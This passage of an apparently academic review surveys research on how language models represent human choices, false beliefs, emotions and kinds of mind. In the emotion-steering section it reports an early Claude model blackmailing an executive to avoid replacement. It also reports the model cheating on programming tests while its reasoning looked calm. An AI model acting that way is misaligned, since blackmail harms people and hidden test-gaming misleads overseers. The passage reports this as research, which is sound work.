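One explanation is that text contains more of what people say about their choices than records of those choices. Liu and colleagues add that editors remove mistakes and faulty reasoning from much of the training text. A model might therefore learn how people justify a good decision without learning how often they make a bad one. However, the training text also includes a great deal about human irrationality, which models can easily draw on. Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described, but rational answers to three questions about risk fell by about 29 per cent. Any explanation based on text must therefore account for why models don't use this knowledge when they predict people.

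Another possible cause is post-training, which often rewards correct answers. Ge and colleagues compared related open models and found that those trained for mathematical reasoning followed expected value more closely in their own choices. Learning from human ratings may have different effects. Bini and colleagues suggest that it makes models' preferences more humanlike, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it teaches models what raters expect of people, but neither group tested its suggestion.

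Asking GPT-4o to reason raised the correlation between its predictions and expected value from 0.28 to 0.94 with no change in its training, which is more direct evidence that the prompt matters. But reasoning doesn't always have this effect. The monkey predictions were less rational even after reasoning, and Ge and colleagues found that models usually chose closer to expected value when they gave a one-sentence explanation than when they gave a mathematical one. Reasoning may simply help a model apply whatever idea of the chooser the prompt suggests, which in the gambling study is someone who wants as many dollars as possible.

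Researchers could separate these causes by testing one family of open models before post-training, after general post-training, and after training in mathematics. They would write new gambles like the $40 example, where people's choices, people's predictions and expected value all differ. One group of people would choose, and another would predict the first group's choices. Each model would predict the same choices, with and without reasoning, and with and without being told that the person wants to maximise dollars. A base model only continues text, so the researchers could give it an unfinished report of the experiment and measure the probability of each ending.

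If the text is responsible, the base model should already predict choices that are too rational, even without the statement about dollars. If post-training is responsible, the base model should predict close to 60 in the $40 example, and the later models should predict lower numbers. If the prompt is responsible, all the models' predictions should move towards 60 when the researchers remove the statement or the request for reasoning. If a model's predictions stayed near 45 throughout, they would match people's expectations of each other.

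Another way to test the text explanation is to train one copy of the base model on records of choices and another on the same amount of writing about choices. Centaur predicted people better after training on choice records, but that result alone doesn't show whether training on essays about choosing would have made its predictions worse.

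## How language models keep track of what people believe

Even a perfectly rational person will look in the wrong place for something that was moved while they were out, so anyone predicting what they will do has to consider what they missed. Psychologists test whether people can do this with false-belief stories like the one about Sally and Anne. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, give an example in which David and Marta come home with wine for a party. David puts the wine in the garage and goes out again for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves it to the fridge. David returns and wants to put out the wine. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the right completion is "garage". In the true-belief version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the right completion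 is "fridge".

Researchers score a model on the probabilities it gives the two words, using log₂[P(garage) / P(fridge)]. If "garage" gets 0.30 and "fridge" gets 0.15, the score is 1, and any score above zero counts as the answer "garage". A model that ignores whether David saw the move will give the same answer to both versions and get half of them right.

### Early successes and later tests

In 2023, Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in large language models, because they could solve many such stories. Tomer Ullman replied that year that trivial changes to the stories made the models fail. Natalie Shapira and colleagues later reported similar weaknesses in a paper whose title compares the models to Clever Hans.

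*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) reports scores that show how uneven the early successes were. In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without Noor seeing. Given two options, GPT-3.5 correctly chose what such a character believed 69 per cent of the time, but correctly chose what the character would do only 19 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so GPT-3.5 usually predicted what someone who knew about the swap would do. GPT-4 scored 98 per cent on beliefs and 81 per cent on actions, but only 53 per cent when it had to infer a mistaken belief from an action.

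According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the leading models matched people on many of these tests by 2026, but simple format changes could still make them fail. If a story looks like a false-belief test but the character knows the truth, a model may still answer as if the character were mistaken, which is nearly the reverse of GPT-3.5's failure.

Models also don't always act on what they can infer. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) describes a negotiation in which a model, when asked, correctly says that its partner wants firewood, but then offers water. The model makes a suitable offer when prompted to consider its partner's mental state.

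### Forty-one models and the statistics of language

Children often hear people talk about what others think, and some psychologists believe this helps them learn to reason about beliefs. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used language models to test how much a learner could pick up from language alone. They gave 192 passages like the one about the wine to 41 models that researchers can download and run themselves. The passages mention each place twice and vary which comes first and last, so a model can't succeed just by choosing the most frequent or most recent word.

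Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4 per cent. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5 per cent, while 613 human participants averaged 82.7 per cent. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

Trott and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. They predicted each participant's answer from a model's score and the wording of the passage, then added whether the character had seen the move. This addition improved the prediction for all 41 models, so none of them had captured everything that mattered to people.

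Most of the models did capture one smaller effect seen in people, who were more likely to answer "garage" after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David goes to get the wine from the". The human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" is a cue that the belief is mistaken, because people often use the word when what follows is uncertain or false. A model can learn this from how writers use the word, without working out what David saw.

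On this evidence, language statistics can explain how people respond to "thinks" but only part of how they respond to what a character knows. Trott and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models, so the second conclusion applies only to the models they tested. A model's failure also doesn't show that the information is missing from text, since a larger or better-trained model might find it.

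### How belief tracking develops in training

Rivière and colleagues gave the same passages to copies of OLMo 2 and another family, Pythia, saved at different points in training. The Pythia models, which had seen at most about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance whatever their size, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in the main stage of training.

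The table shows how two simple rules would answer the four versions of the wine story. Neither rule uses what David saw, so each gets half the answers right.

| Did David see the move? | End of the passage | Right answer | Rule: latest place | Rule: old place after "thinks", otherwise latest place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | David thinks the wine is in the | Garage | Fridge | Garage |
| No | David goes to get the wine from the | Garage | Fridge | Fridge |
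| Yes | David thinks the wine is in the | Fridge | Fridge | Garage |
| Yes | David goes to get the wine from the | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |

At the end of the main stage, the two larger models did better than chance on the first version and worse than chance on the second. Late in training, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the third version suddenly dropped. These results resemble what the rule about "thinks" would produce. But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because the finished 13-billion-parameter model got well over half of the answers right and so must have responded to what David saw. Post-training improved its answers to the second version but didn't remove the effect of "thinks".

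The same model learned to complete "At the end of the story, the wine was in the" before it learned to handle false beliefs, and it answered the factual question more accurately. It could also name Marta as the person who moved the wine to the fridge. But when asked who had put the wine in the garage, it favoured Marta over David. It also favoured "garage" after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", especially in stories where David had missed the move. Marta put the wine in the fridge herself, so her belief should be easy to identify for anyone applying the ordinary concept of belief. The model seems to have represented that somebody in the story was mistaken, but not reliably that it was David.

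Children also learn to say where an object is before they can say where someone wrongly thinks it is. Three-year-olds typically expect a character like David to look in the fridge, as the models did in the second version of the story. Grammar comes early in both children and models. Rivière and colleagues cite a study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues in which OLMo 2 mastered syntax long before it could track false beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that children's success in reasoning about beliefs is linked to learning verbs such as "think" and the clauses that follow them.

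This shared order is only weak evidence that models and children learn the same concept, because any learner, whatever method it uses, has to keep track of the wine before it can keep track of a mistake about the wine. Models and children also learn in very different ways. Children develop these abilities between about three and seven, with help from pretend play, shared attention and conversation. Language models need many times more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

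### Reading and changing a character's belief

Zhu and colleagues looked for beliefs inside Mistral-7B, a small assistant model. They gave it stories like Noor's, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained two probes on each attention head, a component that brings information from earlier words to the current one. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted whether Noor believed it.

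Many heads showed whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance at showing whether Noor believed it, but a group in the middle layers scored above 80 per cent. Whether Noor believes the statement depends on which milk it names and whether she saw the swap. If a head only stored these as two separate numbers, a simple probe could score at most 75 per cent, as with the arbitrary pairs of hotel guests. The best heads therefore probably contained something closer to the belief itself, though Zhu and colleagues picked them from about a thousand.

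To test whether the model used this information, they steered the heads as it answered, changing each head's activity from x to x + ασθ. Here θ is the chosen direction, σ is how much the activity normally varies along it, and α is the strength of the change. The table shows the percentage of questions about beliefs that Mistral-7B then answered correctly.

| Direction of steering | Character knows the truth | Character is mistaken | Both versions right |
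|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "this is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "the character believes this and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

The last direction clearly helped Mistral-7B, which got both versions of a story right much more often. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same method raised accuracy for mistaken characters from 47 to 74 per cent but lowered it for informed ones from 73 to 63. The share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. The steering may have made DeepSeek-7B favour whichever answer contradicted the facts, without making it better at distinguishing mistaken characters from informed ones.

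Zhu and colleagues also ran a version of the reuse test. They applied the direction they had found with questions about beliefs while Mistral-7B predicted actions. The model's accuracy rose from 30 to 40 per cent for mistaken characters and barely fell for informed ones. When the model had to infer beliefs from actions, its accuracy rose from 22 to 38 per cent for mistaken characters but fell from 91 to 73 per cent for informed ones. Some of what the model uses to report a belief therefore seems to help it predict behaviour, as we would expect if it had a concept of belief, but the connection is weak.

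*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar probing results for a model that processes video. Many of its attention heads encoded both the main character's view of events and the view of someone who had seen everything. But models' representations of beliefs seem to be less stable than their representations of facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study by Bortoletto and colleagues in which changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter disturbed models' representations of what a character believed much more than their representations of what was true. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions represented beliefs more reliably.

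To look for mental states, Li and colleagues gave a model a negotiation to read, copied the activity from one of its layers into a second copy of the model, and asked the second copy what each side believed, wanted and intended. They found that the answers were most accurate when the activity came from the early layers, and they conclude that models mainly encode mental states there. But activity in the earliest layers is still close to the words, so the second copy may have been working out the answers from the dialogue. In that case, the results wouldn't show that the first copy had already worked them out.

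### The lookback mechanism

Steering can show that a model uses a state without showing how the model built it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

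The process works rather like a cloakroom. An attendant tears a numbered ticket in two, pins one half to a coat and gives the other to its owner. When the owner comes back, the attendant matches the halves and fetches the coat. Prakash and colleagues call the half on the coat an address, the owner's half a pointer and the coat a payload. The network answers the question about Carla in four steps:

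1. It marks each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second. Layers 20 to 34 hold these marks at the names of the characters and objects.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", as an address. In layers 33 to 38, that word carries this address together with its own mark, "second drink".
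3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the network copies their marks to the last position in the prompt, as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee" and brings back the mark "second drink".
4. That mark now becomes a pointer itself. Between layers 52 and 56, the network matches it to the mark at "coffee" and fetches the word.

Attention heads match pointers to addresses. A head multiplies the pointer p by one learned matrix, W_Q, and the address a by another, W_K. The dot product of the results, (W_Q p) · (W_K a), is the pair's score. The head divides its attention among the words in proportion to the exponential of each score. If "coffee" scores 5, "beer" scores 1 and the other words score low enough to ignore, "coffee" gets e⁵/(e⁵ + e¹), or about 98 per cent of the attention.

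The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment with a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The right answer to this story is "tea", and its mark is "first drink". Prakash and colleagues ran the model on both stories, then copied its activity at the last position from the second run into the first. When they copied from layers after 56, the answer to the original story changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original one. So in those layers, the last position must have held a drink's place in the order, and the network had not yet looked up its name.

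Some stories also say who can see whom. If nothing connects Bob with Carla's cup, the right answer to "What does Bob believe Carla's cup contains?" is "unknown". If the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the answer becomes "coffee". The network forms a mark for this relation while it processes the added sentence. Between layers 24 and 31, it uses that mark to bring information about Carla to the question about Bob. The information is probably Carla's own order mark, but the evidence is preliminary because stories with only two characters leave other possibilities open.

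Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in two other models, with 14 billion and 405 billion parameters, and in stories like Noor's. They studied only cases where the models answered correctly, so their account may not explain the models' mistakes.

### Belief or bookkeeping

Most of this mechanism is not specific to belief. "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?", and a network could use the same marks to track who owns which car. Prakash and colleagues think lookbacks play a basic part in how models reason about any text.

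They also suggest why a text predictor would learn such a mechanism. A model reads a story before it receives the question, and it can't work out the answers to all possible questions in advance. It takes less computation to attach addresses to whatever might matter later and fetch only what a question requires. Order of mention is a convenient address for a reader, but someone who watched Bob and Carla at work would have no order of mention to use, so in this respect the format is specific to a system that processes text.

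What the stored information is about depends on which distinctions the network makes between characters and what it does with them. We can't tell this from the format. A library can shelve its books in the order it bought them without changing what they are about.

The network's use of information about who can see whom comes closest to a concept of belief, because it follows the everyday principle that people know what they have seen. But the network could give the same answers with a simpler record of which drink each character last saw go into each container. Similarly, the apes in the barrier experiment may have recorded only where the actor last encountered the object.

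The two accounts would differ if Carla mistook cola for coffee and filled the cup with it. Someone with a concept of belief would expect her to serve it to a customer who had ordered coffee and to be surprised when the customer complained. Prakash and colleagues tested only answers about what the containers held, not predictions like these.

### Shared machinery for belief and meaning

Understanding what speakers mean also often requires working out what they think or want. When a guest says "It's cold in here", the host may realise that the guest would like the window closed. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and brain-imaging studies suggest that in people it partly relies on the same brain regions as reasoning about beliefs. If a language model also used the same mechanisms for both, it would be using its representations of mental states for more than one kind of story.

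*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on 22 sets of questions about mental states and 16 about pragmatic reasoning. Models that did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's accuracy on the mental-state questions predicted its accuracy on the pragmatic ones better than its scores on two general language tests did.

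A correlation like this could arise without any shared machinery, because models that are better at one task tend to be better at most others. The two language tests only partly rule this out, since one covers grammar and the other simple inferences between sentences. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore also looked inside the models, using a method from brain imaging. They compared each unit's activity during stories that require reasoning about minds with its activity during similar stories that don't, and selected the units that differed most. An earlier study with far fewer stories had found little evidence of such a specialised group of units. Tsvilodub and colleagues report causal evidence that such a group exists, but describe the overall case for shared machinery as only "suggestive".

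### What false-belief stories leave open

Like other fiction, false-belief stories can't easily show whether a model uses folk-psychological concepts or more accurate ones, because the writer makes David's mind work the way everyday psychology describes. At best, correct answers show that a model has some concept of belief, but not which kind.

The verb "thinks" biases people and models in the same direction, even when the character knows the truth. This is better evidence of human-like content, but it may only reflect how people use one verb. The mistake about Marta is evidence against human-like content, at least in the 13-billion-parameter model, though Rivière and colleagues didn't ask people the same question.

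Models may represent characters' beliefs less stably than facts because most sentences don't depend on anyone being mistaken. A model can usually treat a character's belief as the truth and still predict the text almost as well. Similarly, the simulated pedestrians' false beliefs did little to help a network predict where they would go. If this explanation is right, a model trained mainly on detective novels and farces should represent characters' beliefs more stably than one trained on the same amount of news.

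## How language models represent emotions and kinds of mind

Representing emotions should help a text predictor more than representing false beliefs, because a writer's mood can affect almost every word. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a frustrated customer phrases a message differently from a satisfied one. Their April 2026 study looks at how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions.

### Directions for 171 emotions

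The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, twelve on each of a hundred topics. The instructions banned the word and its direct synonyms, so a story about fear had to convey it through what the character did, said and thought. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity about two-thirds of the way through its layers. The direction for an emotion e is

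vₑ = mₑ − m,

where mₑ is the average activity over the stories about e and m is the average over all 171 emotions. Subtracting m removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the patterns that explained half the variation in activity on emotionally neutral dialogues.

A passage scores high for an emotion if the model's activity points along that emotion's direction. The scores seem to depend on meaning. In one prompt, a user says they took a dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the score for "afraid" rises and the score for "calm" falls, although only a number in the prompt has changed.

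To compare the layout with human judgements, the researchers found the two lines along which the 171 directions differ most. The first runs roughly from panic to joy and accounts for 26 per cent of the variation. The second separates calm or reflective states from angry or playful ones and accounts for 15 per cent. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an earlier study of people, positions on the first line correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, and positions on the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, meaning how intense or agitated the emotion is.

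These are the two broadest distinctions people make, and 59 per cent of the variation lies outside both lines. The correlations therefore don't show whether the model separates envy from resentment where people do. The researchers supplied the list of emotions, so the study can show that the model has something like the human categories but can't rule out others.

### What steering did

The directions also affect what the model does. In one test, the model chose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the model had chosen an activity over a rival half the time before steering, it would choose it about 77 per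 cent of the time with the "blissful" steering and 15 per cent with the "hostile" steering.

In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, and steering it equally towards "calm" lowered it to zero. The researchers used an early version because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

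Pushing the model towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so an emotion's unpleasantness alone doesn't explain its effect. A mild push towards "angry" increased blackmail, but a strong one made the model expose the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Most people would expect this of someone in a rage. A general disruption of the model would be unlikely to produce such specific effects. The model's concept of anger therefore seems to share some of the consequences that anger has in folk psychology, as well as its place among the other emotions.

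The "desperate" direction is a less clear case. Steering towards it also made the model cheat more on programming tests that it couldn't pass honestly. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered strongly away from desperation, and about 70 per cent when steered strongly towards it. In the published example, though, its written reasoning stays composed while it cheats. People can hide desperation too, but the direction may partly represent something narrower, such as being about to fail with few options left. Desperate characters in stories are usually in that position, so stories alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

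### A lasting mood or the next few words

In folk psychology, an emotion belongs to someone and often lasts. Suppose a woman is furious with her husband for moving her keys, and then reads a cheerful birthday card aloud to her daughter. A network could represent her anger throughout, or it could represent cheerfulness during the card and anger again when she turns back to her husband. Sofroniew and colleagues found mostly the second pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The directions that represent emotions in the model follow whichever emotion matters most for the current phrase or the next one.

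For example, when a user says that they have taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and feel great, the score for "terrified" rises in the later layers while the model is still reading the message, even though the user isn't terrified. In eight other prompts where the user's mood differed from the mood of a suitable answer, the model's emotion scores at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with its scores just before the reply. The scores just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional tone better than the earlier scores did (0.87 against 0.59).

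The model seems to retain how people feel and look it up when needed, much as Llama fetched the contents of Carla's cup only when a question mentioned them. In another test, the text said that two people felt different emotions and later referred back to each of them. When a word such as "her" referred to the calm person, the direction for "calm" became active again, while activity in the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low.

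The researchers also looked directly for a lasting state by training a probe to identify which of fifteen emotions a character had, using dialogues in which the character might not show the emotion. Guessing would be right 7 per cent of the time.

| What the character does | Probe's accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71 |
| Hides it | 76 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39 |
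| Writes a story | 76 |
| Discusses other people | 83 |

The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues, because on ordinary documents the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. These figures therefore may not show that the model holds a character's mood when nothing in the conversation expresses it. The model could still hold a lasting emotional state in a form that a simple probe can't read.

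This evidence suggests that the model's representations of emotion have human content, but in a form set by the task of predicting text. The model represents roughly the same things as frightening that people would, but its direction for fear becomes active when fear helps to predict the text, whether or not anyone in the text is afraid. The score for "terrified" therefore does not measure the Tylenol user's mood.

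Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model with someone who receives terrible news and stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. That person has the emotion. A closer comparison is someone reading a novel, who only represents the characters' emotions and may not keep each character's mood in mind on every page either. To share the folk concept, the model needs to expect the woman with the keys to still be angry when the card is finished, but it can do so without representing her anger in between.

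### Whoever is speaking

The researchers also generated dialogues in which each speaker had a separate emotion. The model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost unrelated set for the other party's. The emotions were arranged in much the same way in both sets. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant, and both also appeared when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2". Sofroniew and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that when Claude writes a story, the directions temporarily track the character's emotions and may return to tracking Claude's own at the end.

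People have a privileged view of only their own feelings. This model mainly distinguishes the person speaking now from everyone else, which makes sense because the next word it has to predict is usually the current speaker's. Its directions for the other party's emotions also seem to include how the speaker might react. The direction for another person's anger may therefore include some of the speaker's alarm, which would make it partly predictor-relative.

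Post-training seems to have changed how active the emotion directions are more than how they relate to each other. Just before a reply, the emotion scores of the base model and the finished assistant had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training raised the scores for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered those for "playful" and "spiteful". When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered, while the finished assistant said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

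However, the researchers used the same directions for both models and assumed the directions' meaning hadn't changed. They cite other evidence that representations are stable across post-training, but this comparison couldn't have detected a shift in the boundary between, say, guilt and sadness.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, a hypothesis from Marks and colleagues, would explain why an assistant has human emotion concepts. According to it, a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because it has to predict text by and about them. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The network would therefore reuse the concepts it learned for predicting people when it plays the Assistant.

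A strict version of the idea treats post-training as evidence about who the Assistant is. If c is a possible character, x a request and y the answer that training rewards, then

P(c | x, y) = P(y | x, c) P(c) / Σ P(y | x, c′) P(c′),

where the sum covers all the possible characters c′. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the network starts out 90 per cent sure that the Assistant is careful, with 9 per cent for careless and 1 per cent for malicious. Asked for a program, these characters would leave a security hole in it 1, 20 and 50 per cent of the time. After one rewarded answer with a hole, the probability of the malicious character rises from 1 to 16 per cent, and after two it reaches 40 per cent.

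This would explain emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained to write insecure code also starts to express a wish to harm people. But if the user asks for insecure code, all three characters would supply it, so the answer doesn't show which one is speaking. In experiments, models trained on such requests indeed didn't become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues nevertheless think the strict version goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

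Evidence from inside the models also supports this. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. The emotion study is also consistent with this, since the model uses the same emotion directions for the Assistant as for anyone else. But it isn't independent support, because Lindsey and Olah worked on both papers.

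Marks and colleagues themselves raise the objection that researchers may find reused concepts because those are the easiest to interpret, while concepts that a network learned from scratch in post-training might look like noise. The hypothesis is also hard to refute. When a model ranks 9.11 above 9.9, they suggest that the network is trying to play a human-like character but lacks the ability to do it well. If humanlike behaviour supports the hypothesis and strange behaviour is just a failed attempt to be humanlike, little could count against it. They do allow that the hypothesis would be weaker if the Assistant's words served some other purpose, such as carrying hidden messages.

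Other objections are that something other than the character may control the network's behavior. A network rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters wants to do this. Marks and colleagues call this the router view. On a more extreme view, the network has alien goals and only plays the Assistant. They note that networks trained from scratch to play chess and Go learned to pursue goals without any human characters to imitate, and that much heavier post-training could make the hypothesis less accurate. They hadn't noticed it becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

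In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin. Heads means an easy probability question and tails means planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across fifty such messages, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The user is writing the message, so a network that only simulated characters should have done the same. Dumas, in a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the idea that the Assistant has some power over the network that simulates it and can steer text outside its own turn. Another possibility is that post-training gave the network preferences that don't belong to any character.

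Even if the hypothesis is right about the Assistant, it leaves open how the network represents the people it talks to. A router of the kind Marks and colleagues describe would need to distinguish users by what keeps them talking, and that category doesn't have to come from a human character.

### Capacity to feel and capacity to act

People also sort whole minds into kinds. In a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, about 2,400 people compared thirteen characters, two at a time, on eighteen mental capacities. Their answers fell along two dimensions. Experience, the capacity to feel, covers hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, covers self-control and morality. The table gives the scores for six of the characters.

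| Character | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Dead woman | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Robot | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| God | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Five-month-old baby | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Adult man | 0.91 | 0.95 |

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a later study in which people rated ChatGPT higher in agency than in experience. Researchers haven't settled on these two dimensions, however. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites studies that found one, two or three dimensions. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) mentions a rival scheme by Weisman and colleagues that divides minds into body, heart and mind.

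A language model that sorted minds by experience and agency would sort them as people do, whether or not minds really divide that way. *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, a 2026 set of slides by Metzgar, a doctoral student at Princeton, reports a test of this on the 2023 model Llama-2-13B. The results are provisional, since Metzgar marks much of the work as in progress and doesn't appear to have published a paper on it.

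Metzgar gave the base model the same comparisons and looked for two factors in its answers. Both factors mixed experience with agency. The first combined hunger and rage with pride, embarrassment and the ability to recognise emotions. The second combined planning, morality and self-control with some of the more complex feelings.

The overall layout of the thirteen characters matched the human one weakly, but better than chance. After rotating and scaling one layout to best fit the other, Metzgar found a disparity of 0.70, where 0 is a perfect fit and 1 is no fit (p = 0.035). Another measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.41 (p = 0.02). The characters' positions on the second factor correlated at 0.72 with human scores for experience (p = 0.006) and at 0.50 with those for agency (p = 0.09). Positions on the first factor matched neither set of scores.

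The match on the second factor may be weaker evidence than it seems. Across the thirteen characters, the human scores for experience and agency have a rank correlation of about 0.82, because only a few characters, such as God and the baby, rank very differently on the two. A model that ranked characters only by how much mind they have would therefore match both. A better test of whether a model tells the two dimensions apart would include many more characters like those few.

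In other experiments, Metzgar told the chat version of the model that its conversation partner was a human or an AI. A probe could identify which label the model had received with up to 79.5 per cent accuracy. When the same words appeared only as meaningless code words, the best probe reached 55 per cent. Steering the model towards "human" made it ask more questions and use more fillers. The human–AI direction was more similar to contrasts between human and AI attention, emotion and intention than to contrasts between their biological or mechanical processes.

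In social conversations, 23 people used more phrases about mental states with partners labelled AI than with partners labelled human, whereas the model used more with partners labelled human. Metzgar says the model may have learned only that text about humans tends to contain more questions than text about AI.

### Colours, notes and tastes

Language models also arrange some things other than emotions and minds somewhat as people do. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, tested colour, pitch, taste and emotion in several small open models. They gave each model short prompts, such as a request to describe a person who is feeling afraid, and measured the angle between its states for every pair of items. They compared the resulting map with human judgements at each layer.

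At their best, the maps arranged colours in a rough circle like the colour wheel, even though the prompts named colours only by codes such as #9B081A. Musical notes formed an arc from low to high, and emotions spread out by pleasantness and arousal. The overall arrangement of tastes matched people's, but the similarities between individual pairs of tastes matched less well. The match with people was weak in the early layers, peaked further in and usually faded towards the end, where a network prepares its next word.

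Emotion faded least. Singh and Chopra don't explain why, but the result fits the emotion study's finding that later layers represent the emotion of the upcoming words. A speaker's fear affects how almost any sentence continues, while the exact shade of red seldom matters for long. If this is why, the prediction task affects how long a network keeps a human category, even when it doesn't change the category.

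### Whether it is all word use

These models have never seen red or felt afraid, so their maps must come from text. Singh and Chopra cite Karkada and colleagues, who argue that such shapes arise from patterns in how words occur together. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a much simpler system, given only the emotion words, might also arrange them by pleasantness and arousal. A sceptic could conclude that the layout shows only how people use emotion words, not how the model represents minds.

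Some of the evidence reflects more than which words appear near each other. The stories used to find the 171 directions didn't contain the emotion words, and the Tylenol prompts differed only in a number. When a user says they are not feeling an emotion, its direction is active at the emotion word in early layers but almost inactive in later ones. Steering changed choices as well as vocabulary. All this could still come from patterns in text, but they would have to be patterns in how people write about situations and what follows from them.

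That is largely what folk psychology is. People pass it on by talking, and children learn partly from talk which feelings count as jealousy and what jealous people do. If a model distinguishes anger from disappointment as English speakers do in their writing, its categories match the folk ones, wherever they came from. The objection therefore supports the folk-psychological answer for language models. It is a stronger objection to the accurate answer, because word use reflects what people believe about emotions, including their mistakes. Human ratings of pleasantness and arousal mostly reflect those beliefs too.

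But as with Centaur, which also learned from text, finding human categories here is only weak evidence that any good predictor of people would arrive at them. The layout also isn't enough to establish a folk concept. A thesaurus lists "furious" next to "enraged" but doesn't include the idea that furious people may act against their own interests. The steering results therefore matter more here than the correlations with human ratings.

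Researchers could test whether a model's representations of emotions depend on emotion words or on described behaviour by training it on a language that has one word for both anger and grief. If speakers of that language still described angry people as shouting and grieving people as withdrawing, the model would merge the two emotions if its representations depended only on the word, and keep them apart if they depended on the described behaviour.

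## What changes when a predictor is trained for reward

Suppose the developers of a chatbot start rewarding it whenever a user clicks thumbs-up. It might form a new category, such as people who click thumbs-up after any joke about their job. It might instead use a distinction it already had, between vain and modest people, and start to flatter the vain. Or it might flatter everyone without changing how it represents them. Only a new category would mean that reward had changed how the model divides people up, as selling rides did for the predictor in the taxi example. But the replies change in all three cases, so researchers who look only at replies can easily mistake one for another.

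The best test would compare the categories of a base model with those of a copy trained for reward. The study of emotions in Claude made a similar comparison, but it used the same emotion directions for both models, so it couldn't have found a new direction. Most other studies examine the internals of a finished assistant or compare only models' outputs.

### What assistants store about their users

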